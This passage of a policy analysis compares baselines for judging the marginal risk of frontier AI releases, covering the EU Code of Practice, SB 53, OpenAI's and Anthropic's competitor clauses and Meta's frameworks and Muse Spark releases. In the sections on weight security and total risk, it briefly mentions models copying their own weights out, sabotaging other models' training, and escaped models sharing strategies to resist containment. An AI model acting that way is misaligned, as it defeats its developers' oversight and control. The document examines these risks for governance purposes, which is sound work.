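Developers can use different baselines for different purposes. In the earlier invented example, the developer could report that its model is both 32 points above web search and four points above the best model people can already download.

Suppose a regulator had set a limit of 30 points above web search. The existing model, at 28 points, is within the limit, and the new one, at 32, exceeds it. A developer that reported only the four-point increase would not have revealed this. If a limit has been agreed, comparing releases with a fixed baseline therefore shows whether a new one takes the total past it.

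Now suppose a model that scores 65 is already available for download. The new model is still over the limit, but if the two are otherwise equivalent, withholding it would prevent little or no misuse, which only the post-AI comparison can show. The total is still too high and has to be reduced another way, which is the situation Chen and Alaga want developers to prepare for. Greenblatt suggests stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, including customer checks, and thinks it could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, though not from later models that can do advanced bioweapons research.

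OpenAI in effect used both baselines for gpt-oss. The fine-tuned model stayed below the High threshold in biology and was only slightly ahead of existing open-weight models. Together, these results were more reassuring than either alone would have been. If a model exceeds its developer's fixed threshold, the case for releasing it depends much more on which existing model the developer compares it with.

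## The case for allowing only references that meet set conditions

Under a middle view, a developer could cite an existing model only if it passed tests set before the developer had a release to defend. In the earlier example, the other nine developers could still cite recent models that passed, but they couldn't cite the careless developer's model at 150 merely because it exists.

The most detailed tests of this kind are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The relevant rules are in the Code's safety and security chapter, available in full on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable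 models. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers, and the experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15.

### What the EU Code accepts as a reference model

The Code lets a developer do less checking if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The developer makes this claim separately for each risk, so a model might be a valid reference for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. An existing model can be a safe reference if it meets three conditions:

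1. It was on the market before the Code came out, or its developer has completed the Code's full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.
2. The company citing it knows enough about its architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models. It also assumes it for any other model if the company has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the weights.
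3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risk is unacceptable.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference:

1. It looks for ways the new model could cause severe harm, and must foresee none that differ materially from those for the reference.
2. It runs quick, up-to-date benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The new model must not score higher on any of them, beyond a negligible margin of error. The developer can disregard a minor increase if it does not materially raise the risk.
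3. It must know of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and have no other reason to think that the risk is higher.

If the developer lacks information about the reference, or its measurements are noisy, it has to allow a wider safety margin. It also has to justify the whole comparison in its report to the AI Office. If the reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

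Under the Code, a dangerous model can't be a safe reference, so the other nine developers couldn't cite the model at 150. The weak point is the exemption for older models, which need no assessment. DeepSeek R1-0528, which OpenAI compared gpt-oss with, came out in May 2025 and could qualify if nobody had reasonable grounds for concern and the company citing it knew enough about it.

A successful comparison only modestly reduces a developer's obligations. The developer does not have to commission independent external evaluation before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, make some updates to its report, or publish a summary. It must still decide whether the risk is acceptable and explain its decision to the AI Office. The reference model therefore affects how much scrutiny a release gets, and a developer without a suitable reference can still release its model after a full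 assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's May 2026 document on complying with the Code and with Californian law, mentions the "similarly safe or safer" status only as one reason not to update a report.

Suppose the developer of the invented open-weight model that scored 62 in biology wants to use this route. The strongest downloadable rival, at 58, is a valid reference only if it is older than the Code or its developer has filed a report. Even then, the new model fails the benchmark test unless its developer can show that the extra four points make no material difference to the risk. The closed model scored well above the new one, at 75, and can be a safe reference if the same developer made it and has already assessed it fully. But its risk may be acceptable only because the service filters requests and monitors customers. Publishing the new model's weights removes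 both safeguards, so the comparison fails. Neither reference works, so the developer has to arrange the external evaluation.

The rule works best within one company's family of closed models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Once the company has shown that Opus is safe, it could rely on that result for Sonnet if it applied similar safeguards. A competitor's closed model is much harder to cite because outsiders don't have its weights. A competitor's open-weight model is easier to cite, but the weights don't show what data its developer used or left out, and the Code doesn't specify how much a company has to know for its visibility to be "sufficient". These difficulties put new companies at a disadvantage because they have no earlier models of their own to cite.

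The Code also allows small increases to add up. A developer can disregard a minor increase over the reference, report on the new model, and then perhaps use that model as the reference for its next one. Nothing in the chapter rules this out. The main protection is that developers must also judge each model against their own criteria, normally a set of capability tiers that includes at least one the model has not reached. This will stop the accumulation only if the developer set the tiers at sensible levels and does not change them.

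### Why security has a different rule

Commitment 6 of the Code covers the protection of a model's weights against theft and leaks, including by outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download, so a model that equals the best downloadable one still needs protection. Google's security clause is looser because it also exempts a model with similar capabilities.

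The downloadable model does not have to be safe. Its developer may not have assessed it or reported to anyone, and the company claiming the exemption does not have to show that it knows the model well. In this respect Commitment 6 is a post-AI rule. If a careless company publishes the most capable open-weight model so far, every weaker model becomes exempt.

The chapter doesn't explain the difference, but there is a good reason for it. The safe-reference rule relies on resemblance, since a new model that is very similar to a safe one is probably safe too. That reasoning fails if the existing model is dangerous. Commitment 6 relies on substitution, since a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free, whether or not the free one is safe. Substitution works less well for safeguards on use because it doesn't apply to accidents or loss of control.

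Substitution doesn't justify the whole exemption, though. Commitment 6 also requires measures to stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company or sabotaging the training of other models, and the availability of a better free model prevents neither. An exemption limited to theft by outsiders would fit the reasoning better.

The duty to protect weights under Commitment 6 ends when a developer publishes them, so it matters only briefly to a developer about to do so. The release affects everyone else for longer, because it can raise the level below which other companies' models are exempt.

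The Code also doesn't specify how to decide that one model is "inferior" to another. The exemption doesn't specify a test or a capability domain, and a model might be worse at coding but better at virology. Under the chapter, readers should interpret its rules in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, so the sensible reading is that a model must be inferior in the dangerous domains as well as on average. A company could still argue that being inferior on average is enough.

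A larger uncertainty is whether developers can use substitution to justify weaker safeguards on use. Williams and colleagues conclude that the Code seems to allow comparison with open models for security but is less clear about safety. Developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code lists the capabilities of other models on the market among the information they may gather. It neither permits nor forbids the argument that a risk is acceptable because an equally dangerous model is already available for download. The better reading is that a developer should not rely on this argument, since it would be odd if the existence of another dangerous model could justify a release when it cannot excuse the company from external evaluation.

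### US state law

California's SB 53 contains a limited rule on comparators. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the risk from information a model gives out if substantially similar information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website but not DeepSeek. This is close to a baseline without AI, but the exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't help a developer whose model can carry out a cyberattack by itself.

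Anthropic lists SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the first laws to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. If a company wants to rely on a competitor's model, publication at least lets outsiders see what the company's framework allows. OpenAI's framework for SB 53 and the EU Code has no competitor clause and keeps the company's 2021 baseline for biological and chemical threats.

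### OpenAI's and Anthropic's competitor clauses

In 2025 both companies had clauses that let them lower their own safeguards in response to a competitor. The clauses were about deploying models generally, not publishing weights, but they show what conditions a company might accept voluntarily.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A competitor has a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards | A competitor has passed a capability threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world |
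| Proof | OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened | No stated standard |
| Effect on total risk | OpenAI must judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase it | Anthropic assumes that its own contribution would be small |
| Minimum safeguards | Stronger than the competitor's | None stated |
| Other duties | Acknowledge the change publicly and share information to show that its safeguards are still stronger | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate |

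OpenAI's conditions are better on almost every point. OpenAI has to assess the added risk, whereas Anthropic's wording assumes the increase is small and gives that as the reason for lowering safeguards. But only Anthropic promised to do something about total risk, by lobbying for regulation that would reduce it.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism when it appeared. OpenAI said in its announcement that it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". This meaningfully constrains OpenAI if the competitor runs a closed model with good monitoring. But if the competitor has published its weights, almost any monitored service is more protective, so OpenAI could remove most of its safeguards and still comply.

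The same condition is very hard to meet for an open-weight release. A developer that cites another open-weight model as its reference would have to show that its own safeguards are stronger, even though users can remove refusals from both models. It might do this by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, provided that the missing knowledge was hard to add by fine-tuning.

OpenAI's clause seems to have stayed in force until at least September 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework containing the clause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework on 1 September, when it classified Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

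Anthropic replaced its clause when it completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February; version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The old policy committed the company to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable, with an exception for cases where competitors were reckless. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says that Anthropic can't commit to following the recommendations alone. The company therefore no longer needs an exception to fall short of them.

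The new policy instead sets conditions on the argument itself. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it finds that the absolute risk from AI across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other developers' models, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the board's members, must approve the report in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

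This sets a stricter procedure than the 2025 clause but a looser standard. The old clause required a competitor to have passed a threshold, or be about to, and to pose a serious risk to the world. Now Anthropic only has to argue that the risks from its own systems are "relatively lower" given those that other systems unavoidably pose. It has also promised to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is limited. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the reports assess both overall and marginal risk, which lets the company signal that industry-wide risk has become unacceptable.

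The remaining commitments about competitors mostly require more caution. For example, if Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, but Anthropic cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay development. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether these situations have arisen.

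### Checking a claim about a competitor's model

The same lack of information affects claims used to justify weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues divide such a claim into three steps and describe how a company could go wrong at each.

If the reference model is less capable than claimed, a company that relies on the claim would relax its safeguards to match a danger that doesn't exist. Developers struggle to measure even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. A competitor's published results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on tests that aren't comparable. Companies occasionally test each other's models, which helps.

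With an open-weight reference, a developer can avoid much of this problem by downloading the reference and running the same tests on it and on its own model. It can also fine-tune the reference as an attacker would, which OpenAI didn't do with the other companies' models in the gpt-oss study. With a closed reference, an outside developer usually sees only the outputs the service allows, so a refusal may look like a lack of ability.

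A developer judging whether another model has weaker safeguards risks underestimating them. Companies keep some measures secret, and a model's answers don't reveal everything its developer did before release. Two companies may also get equally good protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous methods for evaluating their own safeguards, so they are unlikely to be able to judge anyone else's.

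An open-weight reference makes this step much easier. Nobody can enforce monitoring or account bans on a copy running on an attacker's own computer, so the developer doesn't have to guess at hidden systems of that kind. Refusals and missing knowledge may still hold the attacker back, but a competent tester can try to remove the refusals and teach the model what it lacks. Any protection that survives these changes will show up as lower ability. The developer can therefore combine the first two steps into one test of what the reference can do after a capable attacker has modified it.

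That test describes a capable attacker. A novice who can't modify a model, or who uses it through a website with its own filters, may still face working safeguards. The developer therefore needs to test the reference in the form that each kind of attacker would use. Under the EU Code's definitions, too, any comparison between models has to be between single versions. If a developer compares its own model as released with a competitor's model stripped of its refusals, the mismatch makes its own release look safer.

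**Would total risk stay about the same?** To answer this, a company has to decide how large an increase is "meaningful" and which safeguards it could weaken without exceeding it. For misuse, the answer depends on the conditions already described for the post-AI argument. For loss of control, several escaped models might exchange code or strategies and become harder to contain than any one of them alone.

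Companies also have reasons to get all three steps wrong in the same direction. Williams and colleagues warn that a company may overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitors', and that commercial pressure can make this worse. Publishing the test results for both models would let outsiders check the first two steps if the reference is open-weight. The third is much harder to check because the developer of an open-weight model can't count the copies in circulation or see who is using them.

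## How Meta's frameworks set the baseline, 2025 to 2026

Meta's first safety framework, published in February 2025, left room to include in the baseline whatever other developers had already published. Its second, published in April 2026, leaves much less room to do so. Meta applied the second framework to Muse Spark, a family of models it initially offered only as a service. In October 2026, it published the weights of one of those models.

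### "Uniquely enable"

In the Frontier AI Framework of 3 February 2025, Meta (2025) started from the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network. For each outcome it described threat scenarios, which are paths by which a given actor could use a model to bring the outcome about. It then sorted models into three tiers:

- **Critical:** the model would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario, and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the deployment it had planned. Meta would stop development.
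- **High:** the model would give significant uplift towards a scenario (a real improvement in what an attacker could do) without enabling anyone to carry it out. Meta would not release it.
- **Moderate:** the model would give no significant uplift. Meta could release it.

An outcome also had to pass four tests before the framework covered it. One, which Meta called "net new", required that the outcome could not currently be achieved at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of actor "with existing tools and resources".

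Both phrases could cover other companies' models, though neither mentions them. As with Amazon's similar wording, a downloadable model is arguably an existing tool, and a new model doesn't uniquely enable something that an older one also enables. In the earlier invented example, the new model scored 62, the strongest downloadable rival 58 and web search 30. Suppose an attacker needs a score of at least 55 to carry out a scenario. If the rival weren't available, only the new model would be enough, and Meta would have to rate it critical. But the rival also scores above 55, so the new model doesn't uniquely enable the scenario.

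The model might not reach the high tier either. Meta did not specify in the tier's definition what uplift was measured against, and four points over the rival may not be significant. Meta could then rate the model moderate and release it. The "net new" test could have an even larger effect. If attackers can already cause the outcome with the rival's model, the framework arguably no longer covers that outcome, and Meta would not have to assess later models for it.

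Other models could also affect Meta's baseline through black-market prices. In its cyber scenarios, Meta asked whether an attack would cost significantly less than the same service on the black market, or take only a short time. If criminals already use open-weight models to sell cheaper attacks, black-market prices fall, and an attack using a new model has to cost significantly less than the lower price to meet the cost test.

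"Uniquely" could also be read more narrowly, as contrasting the model only with textbooks and search engines. Meta later defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome, but that leaves unclear whether a model is still essential when a substitute can be downloaded.

An early reader in the AI safety community thought the framework was a stronger commitment than they had expected from Meta, but worried that the high and critical tiers might not really differ. The worry is reasonable, because a model that significantly improves performance on the key tasks will enable the scenario for some attacker who would otherwise have narrowly failed. The tier therefore depends on how skilled an attacker Meta imagines. Meta admitted in a footnote that evaluation was not yet good enough to provide definitive numbers for uplift, so experts would advise on the final judgement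 and senior staff would approve it. Those same people would presumably also decide which existing tools to count.

### What changed in April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, is the second version of the same document. These are the clauses that affect the baseline.

| Clause | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical tier | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | The same, or continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario |
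| High tier | Significant uplift, but not enough to carry out a scenario | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| Moderate tier | No significant uplift | Relevant abilities, but no substantial contribution |
| Action at each tier, from the top | Stop development; do not release; release | Develop with mitigations; deploy with mitigations; deploy |
| "Net new" test | Impossible with existing tools and resources | The same, "but without access to general-purpose AI" |
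| Comparison for cyberattacks | Black-market prices, or a short time | Cost and time feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities" |
| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models | Wider, as explained below |

Meta now says that a model substantially contributes if it is "a material factor" in an outcome. The invented model at 62 would be a material factor in an attack that used it, even if the attacker could have used the rival at 58 instead. The asbestos rulings follow similar reasoning. Meta could still argue that an easily replaced model is not material, since the definition doesn't specify how large the contribution must be or what to compare it with. But that argument was much easier to make when the definition said "uniquely".

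The change to the "net new" test is clearer. If web search gets an attacker to 30 and the scenario needs 55, the outcome stays within the framework no matter how many models other companies publish above 55. Unlike OpenAI, Meta names no baseline year. It uses today's world without general-purpose AI, which avoids some of the problems of measuring against a past date. Specialised AI tools, such as those biologists use to design proteins, apparently still count as existing tools.

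Meta promised to record and justify its modifications in a change log. The log covers the move to "substantially contribute" but not the words added to the "net new" test. Perhaps Meta regarded the new words as a clarification, in which case other companies' models were never meant to count under that test in 2025, though that would have been hard to guess from the 2025 text alone.

The cyber wording is flawed because Meta defines "Frontier AI" as a highly capable general-purpose model "that we are developing for deployment", which means Meta's own models. Taken literally, a world "absent Frontier AI capabilities" still contains DeepSeek, Kimi and every other rival, so the baseline for cyberattacks would include the strongest of them. Meta probably meant advanced AI in general, because the full phrase refers to what is feasible in the whole ecosystem. Using "general-purpose AI" here too could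 remove the doubt.

The last row of the table matters for open-weight releases in particular. In 2025 the framework covered only forthcoming models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones. Open-weight models usually trail the closed frontier by months, so many of them could have escaped the framework altogether, and a model that was covered one year might not have been the next, simply because rivals had moved ahead. The 2026 version covers a model if any of the following is true:

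- it is likely to be more capable in a dangerous domain than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models;
- it is likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards;
- Meta used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it.

The middle condition works as a fixed reference. Once Meta has found one model dangerous without safeguards, the condition covers every later Meta model that equals it, however far the frontier has advanced.

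Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version of the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". That is fair for the baseline, but the prescribed actions sound weaker, since "stop" became "develop with mitigations" and "do not release" became "deploy with mitigations". The Future of Life Institute counts Meta among the companies that have weakened their pledges to pause, and this change fits that description. The practical difference may be smaller than the wording suggests, because in 2025 Meta also planned to add mitigations to a high-risk model until the risk was moderate. For an open-weight model, though, "deploy with mitigations" limits risk only to the extent that the mitigations still work after someone has downloaded and changed the weights.

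### The control group may still use AI

Meta removed general-purpose AI from the "net new" test but not from its uplift studies, which compare a group attempting a task with the new model to a control group attempting it without. The control group can use existing resources "such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models", so the framework contains one baseline without AI and another with it.

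The "net new" test and an uplift study can coexist because they have different purposes. Meta uses the test to decide which outcomes belong in the framework. An uplift study measures how much one model adds to what people can already do, so a control group with access to the usual chatbots is realistic. It would be a problem if Meta used the study to assign a tier.

Suppose 10% of participants in a trial succeed with web search alone, 40% with an existing model and 42% with Meta's new one. The new model's uplift is two percentage points over the existing model, which is Meta's comparison, and 32 points over web search alone. If Meta concluded from the two-point result that its model does not substantially contribute, the model would be classified as moderate risk. If each later model also added only two points over the one before it, and Meta drew the same conclusion each time, no model would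 trigger the safeguards, even though the outcome would remain on Meta's list of catastrophes to prevent.

The definition also doesn't specify which AI models the control group gets. The new model's uplift will look large if the control group has a closed model that refuses most relevant questions, but it could be close to zero if they have a downloaded model with its refusals removed.

How often the baseline matters will depend on how much weight uplift studies carry, and most of the tests Meta describes have no control group. In its cyber assessment, the results don't depend on whether a rival model succeeds at the same tasks. Meta begins with simple capture-the-flag challenges, giving the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, its rating stays at moderate. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and holds back deployment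 until harder tests are complete. Meta then confirms the high rating if, for example, the model breaks into a simulated corporate network without setting off standard alarms, or exploits a critical vulnerability in popular software.

The other domains work similarly. For chemical and biological risks, Meta compares scores, where it can, with a level of performance that would remove an existing bottleneck, such as human expert performance. For loss of control, one checkpoint is whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. If a model does well on initial tests, Meta may add deeper assessments, such as uplift studies.

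The two baselines mostly serve different purposes, but the framework doesn't prevent an uplift study from deciding a borderline case. Meta could fix this by adding a third group with no AI to its trials. It would then have the 32-point and two-point figures from one experiment, and could explain which one determined the tier.

### The reference class

Under both versions of the framework, Meta also compares the model it plans to build with its own existing models and those available externally. In 2025 it based this planning-stage comparison on expected capabilities, the types of input and output, intended uses, expected benefits and computing needs. In 2026 it added the planned form of deployment, from internal use to publication of the weights. Meta uses the comparison to estimate a "reference class" of comparable models, which it then uses throughout development.

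If the new model does better in training than Meta expected from the class, Meta may run further evaluations. Meta also uses the class to anticipate risks and identify the assessments and mitigations likely to suit the model. In 2025, it also let the mitigations on existing models in the class inform its choice for the new one, which could have led Meta to copy a careless rival's mitigations. The 2026 framework's section on choosing mitigations no longer includes that factor, though Meta still uses the class to judge whether available mitigations are applicable.

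Under the 2026 framework, Meta also promises to test the models in the class and publish the results in a "preparedness report" for each new frontier model. The results should cover what the comparable models can do, how they tend to behave and how often they refuse. This could help outsiders a great deal, because they would see the reference models and their scores next to Meta's own. But Meta promises these results only as "comparative context". A model's membership of the class doesn't justify releasing another model, and the tier definitions don't mention the class.

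If Meta wanted to cite a model from the class to justify a release, the framework would put few limits on the choice. "Available externally" covers models of any age, whether they are chatbots that require a login or weights that anyone can copy. Meta sets no conditions on the model's licence or the country where it is hosted. Meta also does not say whether the class changes if a much stronger rival appears between planning and release.

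Another clause is relevant to the condition that two models together must be no more useful than the better one alone. In it, Meta says it may explore how risks arise when someone splits a task between its model and others. Meta doesn't commit to doing this, but it at least recognises the problem.

### Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1

Meta applied the new standard in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026. It concluded that Muse Spark without safeguards was high risk in the chemical and biological domain, and it could not rule out that a public deployment would materially contribute to its threat scenarios. Meta therefore added refusals on dangerous topics, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of possible threat actors. With these safeguards, it judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower. Meta could use all of these measures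 because Muse Spark was a closed model that ran Meta's own assistant.

Meta's comparison with other models would have supported a more lenient rating. Muse Spark beat both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on four of ten tests of biological and chemical knowledge and skill, tied with Gemini for first on one, and trailed at least one of them on the other five. Meta also ran three tests of "bottlenecks", abilities whose absence would normally hold an attacker back, and compared the results with those of three open models, which it identifies in its scorecard only as A, B and C.

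| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A beat Muse Spark on biological threats and matched it on operational execution. Under the 2025 wording, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark did not uniquely enable a biological attack because Model A would do just as well. Meta still rated Muse Spark high in 2026. This is the best evidence that the new wording had a practical effect, although Meta might have given the same rating under the old rules because of Muse Spark's 13-point lead on chemical threats.

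The table also shows how much the choice of reference affects the conclusion. A reader who saw only Models B and C would conclude that Muse Spark was far ahead of any open model. The scorecard doesn't name the models, so a reader can't use it to check how old they are or whether an attacker could still get them.

In some tests, Meta chose comparators based on which models would answer. It left Claude Opus 4.6 out of the chemical and biological comparison because the model refused too often. For a test of social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access), Meta left out the closed models for the same reason and used DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3. Muse Spark scored 57.3, and Kimi K2.5, the best of the three, scored 54.0. Leaving out models that refuse is right for measuring what Muse Spark can do, but readers learn little from it about what attackers can already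 get.

Meta rated Muse Spark's cybersecurity risk as moderate or lower because the model's abilities fell far below the framework's thresholds. It also noted that the model lagged behind its peers, solving 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The gap to the thresholds was the better reason, because a model can lag behind dangerous peers and still be dangerous itself.

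That question came up in July with Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), which covers an updated model that outside developers could use through an API and connect to their own tools. The model's cyber scores had risen, one of them sharply, but were still below those of the leading closed models.

| Benchmark | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
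| Cybench | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| CyberGym | 43.5 | 59.0 | 81.8 | 78.8 |
| ExploitGym | not reported | 0.8 | 14.8 | not reported |
| CyScenarioBench | 0.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 | 16.6 |

Muse Spark 1.1 solved almost nothing on the last two benchmarks, where GPT-5.5 did far better. A developer that included closed rivals in its baseline could easily have reported that 1.1 added nothing. Meta instead said that it could not rule out a high rating for the model without safeguards, and in one passage it went further and said that the model had demonstrated the relevant capabilities. Meta then added safeguards and monitoring for the API and again judged the remaining risk moderate or lower.

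For chemical and biological risks, Meta compared Muse Spark 1.1 mainly with its own earlier model. It found somewhat greater capability but no "qualitatively new" kinds of risk. Meta had already rated the earlier model high and kept that rating, so the moving baseline did little harm here. Scores can also shift even when the reference model hasn't changed. Muse Spark 1.0 averaged 46.2 on the use of biological design tools in the April report and 39.2 in the July one, so a developer should test both models together instead of copying an old score.

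Both reports are good evidence that Meta did not use rivals' models to lower its ratings in 2026, but weaker evidence of what it would do under pressure. A high rating for a closed model requires Meta to add refusals and monitoring, which a large consumer service would probably want anyway. The same rating could block the release of a model whose weights Meta intends to publish.

### The open release of Muse Spark 1.2

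Meta promised in August 2026 to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026). It released them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the release is version 1.2 and says that it comes with support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore use well-supported tools to change the model's behaviour.

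In the short safety section of *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says it gave the model extra safety training because open weights raise considerations of their own. It says the results show strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured, and that the model met the thresholds its framework requires for release. Meta refers readers to the model card released with the weights for details and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

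Meta therefore publicly justified the release by pointing to safeguards and its framework's thresholds. In the announcement's safety section, Meta doesn't cite a rival's model or claim that attackers could already download something equivalent. OpenAI, by contrast, based its case for gpt-oss in large part on comparison with existing open-weight models.

However, meeting a threshold doesn't show that the threshold is absolute. In 2025 a model could stay below Meta's critical threshold because a rival was equally capable. In October Meta named the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which is not the framework it applied in July. The announcement doesn't state the new framework's baseline or whether it keeps the April wording on general-purpose AI. The baseline may not have changed, but it would be unwise to assume so, because Meta changed the "net new" test in April without listing the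 change.

The ratings of the earlier versions make this more than a technicality. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 without safeguards was high risk in the chemical and biological domain, and Meta could not rule out the same in cybersecurity. Its mitigations included monitoring and other measures that work only on a service Meta controls. Version 1.2 is newer and presumably at least as capable, yet Meta judged it fit for open release three months later. There are several possible explanations:

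- the extra training removed dangerous abilities, or made them hard to recover;
- Meta judged that the model's refusals were robust enough even though attackers can retrain it;
- the new framework has a higher threshold or a different baseline, perhaps one that counts models already available for download.

These explanations have very different implications, and Meta's assurance that the model met its thresholds is compatible with all of them.

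Refusals alone would be a weak basis for judging an open-weight release. Meta's example of an acceptable standard in April was at least 80% refusals or safe answers on BioTIER, a test that includes information useful for making biological weapons, and at least 40% against every attack in a typical set. Muse Spark refused 98% on BioTIER. But Meta tested the deployed system, including any protections around the model, while a downloaded copy has only the protections in its weights, which the user can retrain.

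Under the April framework, if Meta was considering an open release, it would train the model further in the dangerous domains to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it, and it would test the safeguards against adversaries who could retrain the model themselves. Meta also promised to update a model's preparedness report promptly when the model moved from closed deployment to open release. If the new framework keeps these commitments, the full evaluation report should include results for a retrained Muse Spark Open, ideally alongside results for a rival model that Meta retrained in the same way.

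If Muse Spark Open is the most capable open-weight model from the United States, as the title of its announcement says, Meta would probably have had to cite a foreign model, most likely a Chinese one, to argue that an equivalent was already available for download. But the title is about general ability, and an older American model could still be as good at biology.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered a different kind of justification in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that accompanied the August promise. He calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety and argues that concentrating superintelligence in a few institutions is dangerous. This argument about the benefits of wide access could support an open release even if the release added some risk. It doesn't require a reference model, but it also doesn't show that the added risk is small.

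Meta has not applied the marginal-risk argument to all its systems. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that the company is keeping Muse Wonder, a more advanced system, proprietary. The reason might be that Muse Wonder exceeds a fixed safety threshold, is well ahead of anything already available for download, or is worth more as a paid service.

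## Which release dates count

Meta's 2026 framework sets no age limit for models in its reference class, but a candidate's age matters under all three views.

| Candidate | Strongest model available | Fixed baseline | Set conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own earlier model | Only if people can download it and nothing better is out | Only if it predates the baseline | Yes, if fully assessed and similarly safeguarded |
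| Rival's model, released long ago | Only if nothing better is out | Only if it predates the baseline | Yes, if it passes the tests |
| Rival's model, released days ago | Yes, if it is the strongest | No | Rarely, because few people have tested it |
| Rival's model, announced but not downloadable | No, but it may shorten the period of added risk | No | Rarely, because outsiders lack the weights |
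| Rival's model, merely expected | The same, with less certainty | No | No |

### Models already released

Under the EU Code, a developer can most easily cite its own earlier model, which it knows best, but attackers may be unable to download that model. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that extra safety training lowered Muse Spark Open's score by about one point, compared with Muse Spark 1.2, on a general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. If Meta had cited 1.2 as its reference model, the release's marginal risk would have seemed slightly negative. But Meta had offered 1.2 only as a service, so the comparison would have left out the effect of publishing the weights.

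A rival's older open-weight model is easier to defend as a reference, since attackers have had time to find it and testers have had time to examine it, but it sets the post-AI baseline only until a better model comes out. According to the forecasting service FutureSearch, the top open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index changes every month or two. An older model can still be strong enough to serve as the reference for a release that is some way behind the leaders. For example, Lambert placed Muse Spark Open, released in October, behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, released in July and August.

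Under a fixed baseline, a model doesn't become acceptable with age. For example, if the baseline is the world as it was in 2023, GLM-5.3 will still not be part of it in 2030.

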